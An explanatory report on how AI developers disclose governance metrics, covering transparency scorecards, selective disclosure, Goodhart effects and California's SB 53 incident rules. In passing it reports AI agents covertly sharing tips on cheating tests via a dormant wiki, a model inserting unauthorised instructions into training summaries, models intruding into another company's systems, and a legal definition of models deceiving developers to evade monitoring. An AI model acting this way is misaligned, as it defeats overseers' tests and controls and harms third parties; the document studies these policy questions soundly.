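# Public disclosure of governance metrics by AI developers

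## What a governance metric is and how it can mislead

A governance metric is a count, a rate or a yes-or-no fact about how an AI developer controls the risks of its models. Examples include the number of people who work on safety, the share of new models that went through every planned test before release, and whether the committee with power to block a release met last quarter. Benchmark scores are not governance metrics, because they measure what a model can do. Governance metrics matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of these companies already publishes a safety framework, which is a policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a stated threshold. With each major model, they also publish a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.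 Even a careful reading of both documents may not reveal whether the safeguards were running last month.

### Who lacks the information, and who would use it

Most of the evidence on how an AI company manages risk stays inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists problems during training and the results of internal tests among the things policymakers often lack information about. Published test results fill only part of the gap. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders can rarely tell under what exact conditions a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or left out bad findings. (They want independent audits of AI companies, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI models.) Developers may not even name the people responsible. *Evaluating AI Providers'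 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% for openness about its governance structure because its framework mentioned only "appropriate corporate governance bodies". When a company uses a model internally before releasing it, outsiders have no product to test.

Governments can use such information when they buy AI systems, write rules for them and decide where to spend a small enforcement budget, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Customers, investors and insurers want to know whether the safeguards a company promised exist. Journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. Employees are a less obvious audience, but they can compare a published claim with what they see at work. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) relies on this in proposing to make it illegal for a developer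 to lie about following its own framework. An employee who knew of the lie could then report it as a breach of law, and existing whistleblower protections would apply.

### Five kinds of disclosure

| Kind | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the developer spends on controlling risk | Safety staff; share of computing power for safety research; days an outside tester had with a model before release |
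| Process | How consistently the developer follows its procedures | Share of releases fully tested beforehand; exceptions granted to policy; share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviewed |
| Outcome | What went wrong, and how the developer dealt with it | Number of incidents; days needed to fix them; near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not |
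| Operating status | Whether a safeguard that exists on paper is staffed, in use, suspended or bypassed | Monitoring of internal models switched on or off; empty seats on a safety committee; a reporting channel that nobody reads |
| Compliance breach | A failure to do what the law or the developer's own policy requires | Releasing a model before a test that the framework demands; missing a legal deadline |

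Inputs are the easiest to count but the least informative about safety, since a company can hire fifty safety researchers and ignore them. Process figures are more informative but can still mislead. If a developer granted no exceptions to its policy last year, its staff may be disciplined, or they may not bother to request exceptions.

Most people care about outcomes, but the number of bad outcomes a developer reports goes up when it looks harder for them. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of model misalignment, its term for models that fail to follow human values and safety goals. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in one of these cases an unreleased model slipped unauthorised instructions into summaries it wrote during training, and that OpenAI identified 27 such summaries. A company with weaker monitoring might have found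 only four and published a figure that looked better.

A description of a developer's safeguards is easy to mistake for evidence that they are running. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers list the safeguards on models they use internally, such as output monitoring and logs of interactions. A developer could truthfully list output monitoring even if engineers had turned it off for two weeks to save computing power. To find that gap, one has to ask for the hours of operation. Another of the paper's questions, whether the developer has tried to fool its own monitors, comes closer to covering operating status.

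Developers should report each compliance breach individually, because a compliance rate doesn't show how serious the breaches were. A developer that followed its framework for 99 out of 100 releases has a compliance rate of 99%, even if the exception was its most dangerous model. As Bommasani and colleagues note, a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may have broken no law, so a duty to report only illegal conduct would not cover it.

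### When to publish, and to whom

A developer can publish governance metrics when it releases a model, after an event, or at fixed intervals. System cards are published with releases, so they leave out what happens between releases and what a company does with models it doesn't release. Reports after an event arrive while they are still useful, but someone must first decide that an event has occurred. A company that reports at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, has to report the bad periods too, and readers will notice if a report is missing.

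The right interval between updates depends on how fast the fact changes. Brundage and colleagues would examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture periodically, and again after a major release or a serious incident. They would leave fast-changing technical settings to continuous automated monitoring. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Charnock and colleagues combine a fixed interval with an event trigger, suggesting that developers report certain test scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

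A developer can disclose a metric to the public, to a government in confidence, or to a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public summaries and sending sensitive detail to regulators and trusted reviewers. California law already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Confidential channels let a company share more, but nobody else can check what happened.

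In a 2026 case, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, spent roughly two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board to swap tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. The European Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when the report had arrived. So the public could not tell whether OpenAI had informed the regulator promptly or after the press learned of the story.

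Reviewers under a confidentiality agreement see more than the public does, but they usually need the company's permission to see it. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that independent groups have to consider how hard they can press a developer without losing the access their work depends on.

### Reasons for publishing and for withholding

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed a state AI safety bill. The report begins its case for transparency with historical examples. In the 1950s, tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking, while their own research confirmed the harm. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. Oil companies did something similar a generation later. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming well, but the company told the public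 that such forecasts were speculative. In both industries, the people with the best evidence also had the strongest motive to play it down. The tobacco evidence came out decades late, largely through lawsuits.

Bommasani and colleagues draw from this a policy they call "trust but verify". They argue that developers know their technology best, so the law should require them to publish what they know, and someone independent should check it. The report identifies five areas in which developers disclose little: where training data comes from, safety practices, security practices, testing before release, and the effects of models once in use. It often favours public disclosure over disclosure to officials alone, because governments have limited resources for finding harm. It also predicts a "race to the top", in which companies improve their safety practices because everyone can see which ones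 lag.

If the tobacco analogy holds for AI, it mainly supports disclosing outcomes, breaches and unfavourable test results. Tobacco companies hid findings about harm, and they could have published the headcount of their research departments every year without revealing those findings.

Developers have also argued publicly for disclosure. In July 2025, Anthropic argued that published frameworks and system cards would help people tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones and give policymakers evidence on whether to regulate further. It also argued that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing what they now publish by choice. Its proposal would let each company certify its own compliance and redact sensitive passages, and would not require figures on incidents or exceptions. OpenAI went further in one respect. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which accompanied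 the six cases of September 2026, says that decisions about the course of AI development need evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves".

Security is the most serious reason for withholding information. Details of a safeguard can help an attacker bypass it, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use them too. Trade secrets come next. The share of computing power that a company devotes to internal use would reveal its research strategy, and a sudden jump might push rivals to speed up. Other reasons include privacy, the cost of reporting and, in the United States, free speech, because a duty to disclose compels a company to speak. American courts are more likely to uphold such a duty when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A count of incidents would seem to pass that test more easily than a company's forced opinion on how dangerous its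 model is.

Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, and that publishing what competitors already know does them little harm. This seems right for most governance metrics. For example, publishing the number of exceptions to a testing policy does not help an attacker. Operating status is a harder case because announcing that monitoring is down today would invite attacks, so a company could reasonably wait until monitoring is repaired before disclosing the outage.

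Other critics think disclosure achieves too little. They use the term "transparency washing" for companies publishing a great deal while nothing changes. Brundage and colleagues share part of this worry, because many important details will stay confidential and those that are published often take an expert to interpret.

### Selective disclosure

A company can mislead readers with true figures through selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable facts and withholding unfavourable ones. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines corporate greenwashing this way and gives the example of American electric utilities, which could report their greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary federal programme either for the whole company or project by project. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities reported reductions while their emissions rose. Utilities outside the programme cut their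 emissions over the same period. The participants broke no rule, because a utility that reported by project could describe its successful projects and leave out its total emissions.

An AI developer could do the same by publishing full test results for its flagship model and nothing about the smaller models it released that month.

In theory, readers should see through this. If they know that a company has a figure it has not published, they can assume the worst, which gives every company with a better figure a reason to publish. This reasoning fails when readers cannot tell whether the company has the figure. Lyon and Maxwell's model assumes that uncertainty, and the assumption fits AI well because few outsiders know whether a given developer even counts the exceptions it grants to its testing policy. A standard list of metrics would help, provided companies had to write "we do not measure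 this" where that was true. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, punishing one-sided reports deters greenwashing but also leads some firms to disclose less about their performance.

### Goodhart's law and the vanishing incidents

Selective disclosure leaves each figure intact, but a figure can also become misleading in itself. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people stand to gain or lose by it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The "race to the top" is exposed to this problem because it works only if customers and governments judge companies by what they publish.

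Suppose a developer records 100 incidents in a year and closes 60 of them within 30 days, for an on-time rate of 60%. Large customers begin to compare developers by this rate, and a manager reviews the 40 slow cases and decides that 34 of them were not incidents. The developer now has 66 incidents, 60 of them closed on time, and its rate is about 91%.

| | Incidents | Closed within 30 days | Rate |
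|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| After relabelling 34 slow cases | 66 | 60 | 91% |
| After real improvement | 100 | 91 | 91% |

The last two rows have the same rate. To reach it honestly, the developer would have had to close 31 more cases on time, but relabelling produced the same rate without fixing anything. Relabelling is tempting because changing the label on one slow case takes a minute and adds 0.6 of a percentage point, compared with a full point for closing one more of the original 100 cases on time.

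Publishing the raw count beside the rate exposes the trick only if the count includes every report that came in, before anyone sorted them. A reader who sees "66 incidents, down from 100" will probably take that for good news too. A fixed definition of "incident", published in advance, makes it harder to discard cases afterwards. The most direct check is a log of reclassifications that records the date of each change, who made it and why. The log also protects an honest developer, because some of the 34 reclassified reports may really have been false alarms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a similar log for information that researchers withhold, together with random spot checks, so that anyone who fabricates a record always risks being caught. The paper aims to make gaming visible and risky, but does not promise to end it.

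The difficult part of a governance metric is defining what it counts, as the German wiki incident showed. OpenAI said that it had regarded the episode as misalignment, similar to cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such things. This explanation had some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European reporting categories cover serious security breaches and serious harm, and that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of them. OpenAI could have published an accurate count of "serious incidents" under those categories and left the wiki out. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits on the wiki to AI agents, and a developer could count them as one incident or as thousands.

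Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition, so that reports are consistent, and widening it as new kinds of problems appear. After each change, the new figures can't be compared with the old ones unless the developer recalculates the previous year's figures under the new definition. Incidents that nobody recorded will be missing from the figures under any definition. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggest that such systems may work better when people who report get some protection from penalties.

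## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and other scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few attempts to track what AI companies disclose from year to year. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that other products can build on.) Researchers at Stanford and several other American universities have run the index since 2023. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company has made public. Other groups have produced their own scorecards and questionnaires. These efforts matter for governance metrics because they come close to the standard list that would make selective disclosure harder, and they show how companies respond when outsiders rank them by what they publish.

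### How the Index works

The index's third edition came out in December 2025. It has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (such as training data and computing power), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens once people use it. Only three indicators are listed under accountability, though others touch on governance by covering incident reporting, risk thresholds or outside testing.

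*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The researchers contacted 23, and seven agreed to write a report covering all 100 indicators. For six more that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers wrote the reports themselves after searching websites, system cards and regulatory filings. An AI agent ran the same search. On average, it found material that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and overlooked material that they had found on 8. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, so a person had to check its work. The remaining companies got no score. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

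Two researchers then independently gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its provisional scores and had a week to reply. Companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by 9.71 points. The final average was 40.69, so nearly a quarter of it came from this rebuttal stage. (Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had fixed the scores. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the California report and helps lead the Index, reviewed his contributions.)

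Indicator 96 concerns a real governance metric. A company earns the point if it publishes statistics on enforcing its acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with a model. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives Anthropic the point for publishing that it had banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed 1,000 bans. Readers can calculate from these figures that about 3% of appeals succeeded. Much less detail would have earned the point, since a company needs to publish only statistics such as violation counts or actions taken, or report that it does not enforce its policy.

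### Three years of scores

| Edition | Average score | Highest score | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 54 | 10 | Researchers |
| May 2024 | 58 | 85 | 14 | Companies |
| December 2025 | 40.69 | 95 | 13 | Seven companies; researchers for the other six |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the Index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller firms that sell AI to businesses, came next with 72 and 66. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and the French developer Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

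Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. The first edition counted only what companies had already made public. For the second, the researchers asked companies for reports and published them, and each company disclosed new facts on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company that appeared in both editions added information. This is the best evidence so far that a scorecard can lead companies to disclose information they would otherwise withhold. Some of the new facts were modest, however. Several companies gained points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data.

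Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the Index's 2025 results. The fall in the average score, from 58 to 40.69, exaggerates the decline because four of the 13 companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) were new to the Index and averaged only 21.5. Going by the published scores, the nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. Their drop of five or six points accounts for about a third of the fall, and the rest came from the change in which companies were scored.

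Even those five or six points are hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators so much that a company disclosing the same facts in both years could have received different scores. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were modified and 55 were new. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as loosely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A few became easier. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest data sources, and they can get credit for saying that another firm, such as a cloud provider, holds the information.

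The clearest evidence of decline is in individual answers. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs stopped giving figures for its energy use and carbon emissions, although it still came third. OpenAI also withdrew information that directly concerns governance. Its system card for GPT-4 explained how human reviewers and automated systems caught customers who broke its rules, and when the company would warn, suspend or ban them. The card for o3, the model the researchers assessed in 2025, has far less on the subject. Part of Mistral's fall reflects a change in business strategy, because anyone could download its 2024 flagship model but not its 2025 one.

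The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). No new edition had appeared by early December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether the drop was temporary or the start of a trend.

### What a point proves

A point shows that a company's statement was specific enough to satisfy two scorers, not that it was true. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned its first point with one sentence listing four ways it acquires training data. The scorers could judge whether the sentence answered the question, but the procedure gave them no way to check whether the list was complete.

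*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) similarly criticizes the 2024 edition for depending on companies' cooperation and self-reporting. It proposes having several language models score hundreds of AI models from public documents. That would remove the need for cooperation, but public documents are also self-reported. It would also miss facts that companies publish only when someone asks. On 59% of the 2025 indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that had written their own reports scored points.

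A company can earn a point for disclosing a practice whether or not the practice is good. It gets the same point for describing a body that reviews important decisions before a model's release as for stating that it has no such body. The indicator on whistleblower protection works the same way. Anthropic lost a point because the terms of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, were not public. It would have got the point if it had declared that it had no bounty.

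These rules look perverse, but a rule that gave points only for good practices would encourage companies with bad ones to say nothing. The mistake is to treat the total as a grade for responsibility, as IBM did when it promoted its 95 in an article called IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. (Granite is the IBM model that the researchers assessed.)

The Index is weakest at showing whether governance mechanisms are operating and what results they produce. The oversight indicator doesn't require a company to say whether its oversight body has met recently or has ever stopped a release. Anthropic earned the point for its "security incident reporting protocol" while stating that, for security reasons, it does not commit to disclosing its own security issues. A reader who sees a 1 beside "security incident reporting" could easily assume that Anthropic reports its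 incidents.

Another problem is that the index weights its 100 points equally, so disclosing how much water a training run used counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests. The individual answers are more useful than the total here, and they suggest that companies disclose what flatters them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk tests when they released the model. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, but only three published evidence on how well those safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that capability scores help sell a product, while risk results could help someone sue.

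### Why companies that wrote their own reports scored higher

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. A company knows things about itself that no outsider could find, such as how it organises the staff who build the model. Companies willing to write a report may also be more open to begin with.

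To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something anyone can find, such as a change log or the model's weights. Writing a report gives little advantage on these. Companies that wrote reports still scored 4.6 out of six, against 3.5 for the others, so they probably are more open in general. But this gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores, which were more than twice as high for companies with reports. Their higher totals therefore seem to reflect both greater openness and the advantage of writing a report, though six indicators are not many to go on.

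Anthropic scored 46 without writing a report, ahead of Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote one. Its staff engaged at length with the researchers during the rebuttal stage, so a company's effort may matter more to its score than who writes the first draft.

Practice at answering may also raise a company's score. In 2025 the researchers supplied an example answer for every indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of those examples. This is a mild case of a company adapting to a measure, and it is largely harmless because answers in a standard format are easier to compare. But some of the gap in scores between IBM and its rivals may come from IBM's care in filling in the form.

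The type of customer also seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, against about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask what data went into it, and IBM's promotion of its score suggests that such customers care. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored 39, and one of the companies that refused to take part argued that this kind of transparency does not suit a firm with business customers.

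### Why the largest developers came out in the middle

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that works on the safety and security of advanced AI. Five of its six members were in the 2025 Index, and all scored in the middle: Anthropic with 46 points, Google with 41, Amazon with 39, OpenAI with 35 and Meta with 31. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

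The Foundation Model Transparency Index also considers whether the Frontier Model Forum coordinates what its members disclose, and reports no known evidence that it does. The results give little support to the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. But Meta matched each of the other members on fewer than 70, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, matched each other on 88.

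A simpler explanation is that the five companies are in similar circumstances. They can afford staff to write usage and privacy policies, which earn points in the part of the Index about how people use the model. They also face copyright lawsuits and fierce competition, which discourage them from disclosing anything about training data or computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 points available for inputs. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could help rivals reconstruct its methods. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantage for 27 of the 100 indicators. A good result on policies and a poor one on inputs produce a middling total, even if the company gave no thought to the ranking.

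This explanation also fits Meta better than the researchers' own, because a company anxious about a low rank is unlikely to have let its score halve. Microsoft, the Forum's sixth member, avoided the risk of a low rank by declining to take part, so it received no score. Trade secrecy can't be the full explanation either, because IBM and Writer disclosed all the information about computing power that the Index covers, though they had less to protect. IBM put the cost of building its model at about $10 million, and developers disclose the least about the models that used the most computing power, according to outside estimates.

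### The AI Safety Index: grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge whether companies' practices are good, which the Transparency Index does not. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies. Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the area grades to get an overall grade for each company.

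No company scored above a C+. The table shows the eight companies that appear in both indexes. On the institute's scale, an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 |
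| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 |

The two rankings are broadly similar, and Anthropic leads both. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both teams rely mainly on what companies publish, so a company that publishes little will score poorly on both.

The scorecards differ most on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. It earned points in the Transparency Index for describing its model's design and training hardware, but none for monitoring after release. It has no published safety framework, and the panel gave it an F in four of the six areas. A developer can be fairly open about its technology while disclosing almost nothing about how it governs itself, and the Transparency Index total combines both kinds of disclosure.

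Expert grades allow for judgements that a yes-or-no indicator can't capture. For example, the panel criticised xAI because no procedure links crossing one of its risk thresholds to a decision about release, which leaves the thresholds with little force. But nobody can retrace how a company got its grade, because the experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Experts can also interpret the same lack of information in opposite ways. Some found little to evaluate in how some of the low-ranked companies treat whistleblowers, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. Ratings of companies' environmental and social records show similar disagreements.

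Some indicators don't measure safety practice. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that fully disclosed its safeguards could still get no credit on the second indicator because it disagreed with the statement.

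The AI Safety Index is better suited than the Transparency Index to comparisons over time, because 35 of its 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The grades still depend on what companies choose to reveal. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and for the first time xAI was not among them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often cannot distinguish poor safety practices from poor disclosure.

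### Coverage and the G7 questionnaire

All of these assessments cover few developers, and their selection criteria differ. The AI Safety Index selects companies mainly by how capable their models are, so it leaves out IBM, the most transparent company in the Stanford ranking. A 2026 report by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, covered 13 organisations.

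The G7 group of rich democracies has taken a looser approach. Under its Hiroshima AI Process, developers volunteer to answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the answers without scoring them. Companies write in their own words and decide how much detail to give, which makes it easier for very different organisations to take part. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, found that this flexibility limits how far readers can compare companies. For example, one developer could answer a question about incidents with a count, and another could describe its procedure for handling them.

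The AI Safety Index includes an indicator for whether a company submitted answers to this questionnaire. This encourages companies to take part, which is useful while participation is voluntary, but vague answers count as much as precise ones for this indicator. The Stanford researchers avoid this problem by defining in advance what counts as an answer. For example, a company gets the point for training data size only if it gives the size of each type of data it used, to at least one significant figure. A questionnaire could set similar rules for governance metrics by asking for the number of incidents reported to the company in the past quarter, or the date its safety committee last met.

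## State laws in the US and the EU Code of Practice: what is public and what is confidential

The groups behind the scorecards could only ask companies for information. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish some of that information. New York enacted a similar law in late 2025, and Illinois in mid-2026. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties, and most of the leading developers have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them.

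Under each regime, companies publish their policies and summaries of test results, but they send incident reports to the authorities rather than the public. Those reports are the closest these regimes come to an outcome metric. In California, the authorities also receive assessments of models that a company uses internally.

### What SB 53 makes developers publish

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Those that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates, are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text.

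A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry out the framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the new rules can be in effect for up to 30 days before the public sees them.

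The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of *SB 53*, a developer only has to explain whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A framework that mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies", as Google DeepMind's did in 2025, might well meet the requirement on internal governance.

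The second public document is a transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need to include only their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains this information.

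"Deploy" here means making a model available to a third party. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, however powerful it is.

SB 53 allows developers to redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted original for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to check the redactions when the document is published, but an investigator could later compare the published version with the original.

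### What California receives in confidence

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they give the Office another "reasonable schedule" in writing. They don't have to make that schedule public, and the law doesn't specify what a summary should contain.

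Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly committee's analysis treats these as separate duties, so a company that has alerted the police must still report to the Office within 15 days.

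The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend it later. Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

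SB 53 exempts all of these filings from California's public records law. The Office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The Office must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

The public will see this information mainly through annual summaries. From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. According to the Assembly committee, neither summary will reveal which developer a report concerns.

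Anonymous totals from so few companies are hard to use. If the summary lists four incidents, readers won't know whether four developers had one each or one developer had four. A total of zero could mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported anything. One advantage of anonymity is that customers can't judge a company by the total, so a company can't improve its public standing by relabelling incidents, as the developer did in the earlier example of slow cases. A company may still want to keep an incident from the state.

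Another provision could make the total incomplete. The Office may designate a federal rule as equivalent to California's incident reporting, and a developer can then comply by following the federal rule. The statute expressly allows this even if the federal rule requires no report to California. A developer could therefore report an incident only to the federal government, and the Office might have no report to review.

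### What counts as a critical safety incident

The usefulness of the reports depends on the definition, which has four parts. A critical safety incident is any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
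3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form and risks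 from lawful activity of the federal government.

Three of the four parts apply only after people have been harmed or property damaged. If thieves copy the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody gets hurt, the developer has no duty to report the theft to the state. It probably also has no duty to report a model that escapes its control and destroys $900 million worth of property without injuring anyone. Both are very serious safety events, and the theft is a clear example of a near miss.

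Only the part on deception can catch a problem before it does damage, and applying it requires a difficult judgement. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model inserted unauthorised instructions into summaries it wrote during training. To decide whether that was a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have to determine whether the model was deceiving the company, whether it was trying to get around controls, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A company could answer no to any of these in good faith, and the state would never learn that the company had considered the question.

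SB 53 also did not cover the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models into another company's systems, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

The law's chapter on whistleblowers defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, theft of weights counts if it damages property, and the definition covers all foundation models instead of only those above the computing threshold. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, since the law protects staff whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen what their employer must report.

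Because of its computing threshold, SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with smaller models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and AI agents also urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Such an attack need not involve a frontier developer, so it might never be reported under a law that relies on frontier developers' reports.

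### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks, which is close to the rule Anthropic proposed in July 2025. A good-faith exception protects a company only if the statement was both honest and reasonable at the time. If a spokesperson sincerely says that monitoring is running without having asked the engineers, the statement is honest but may not be reasonable.

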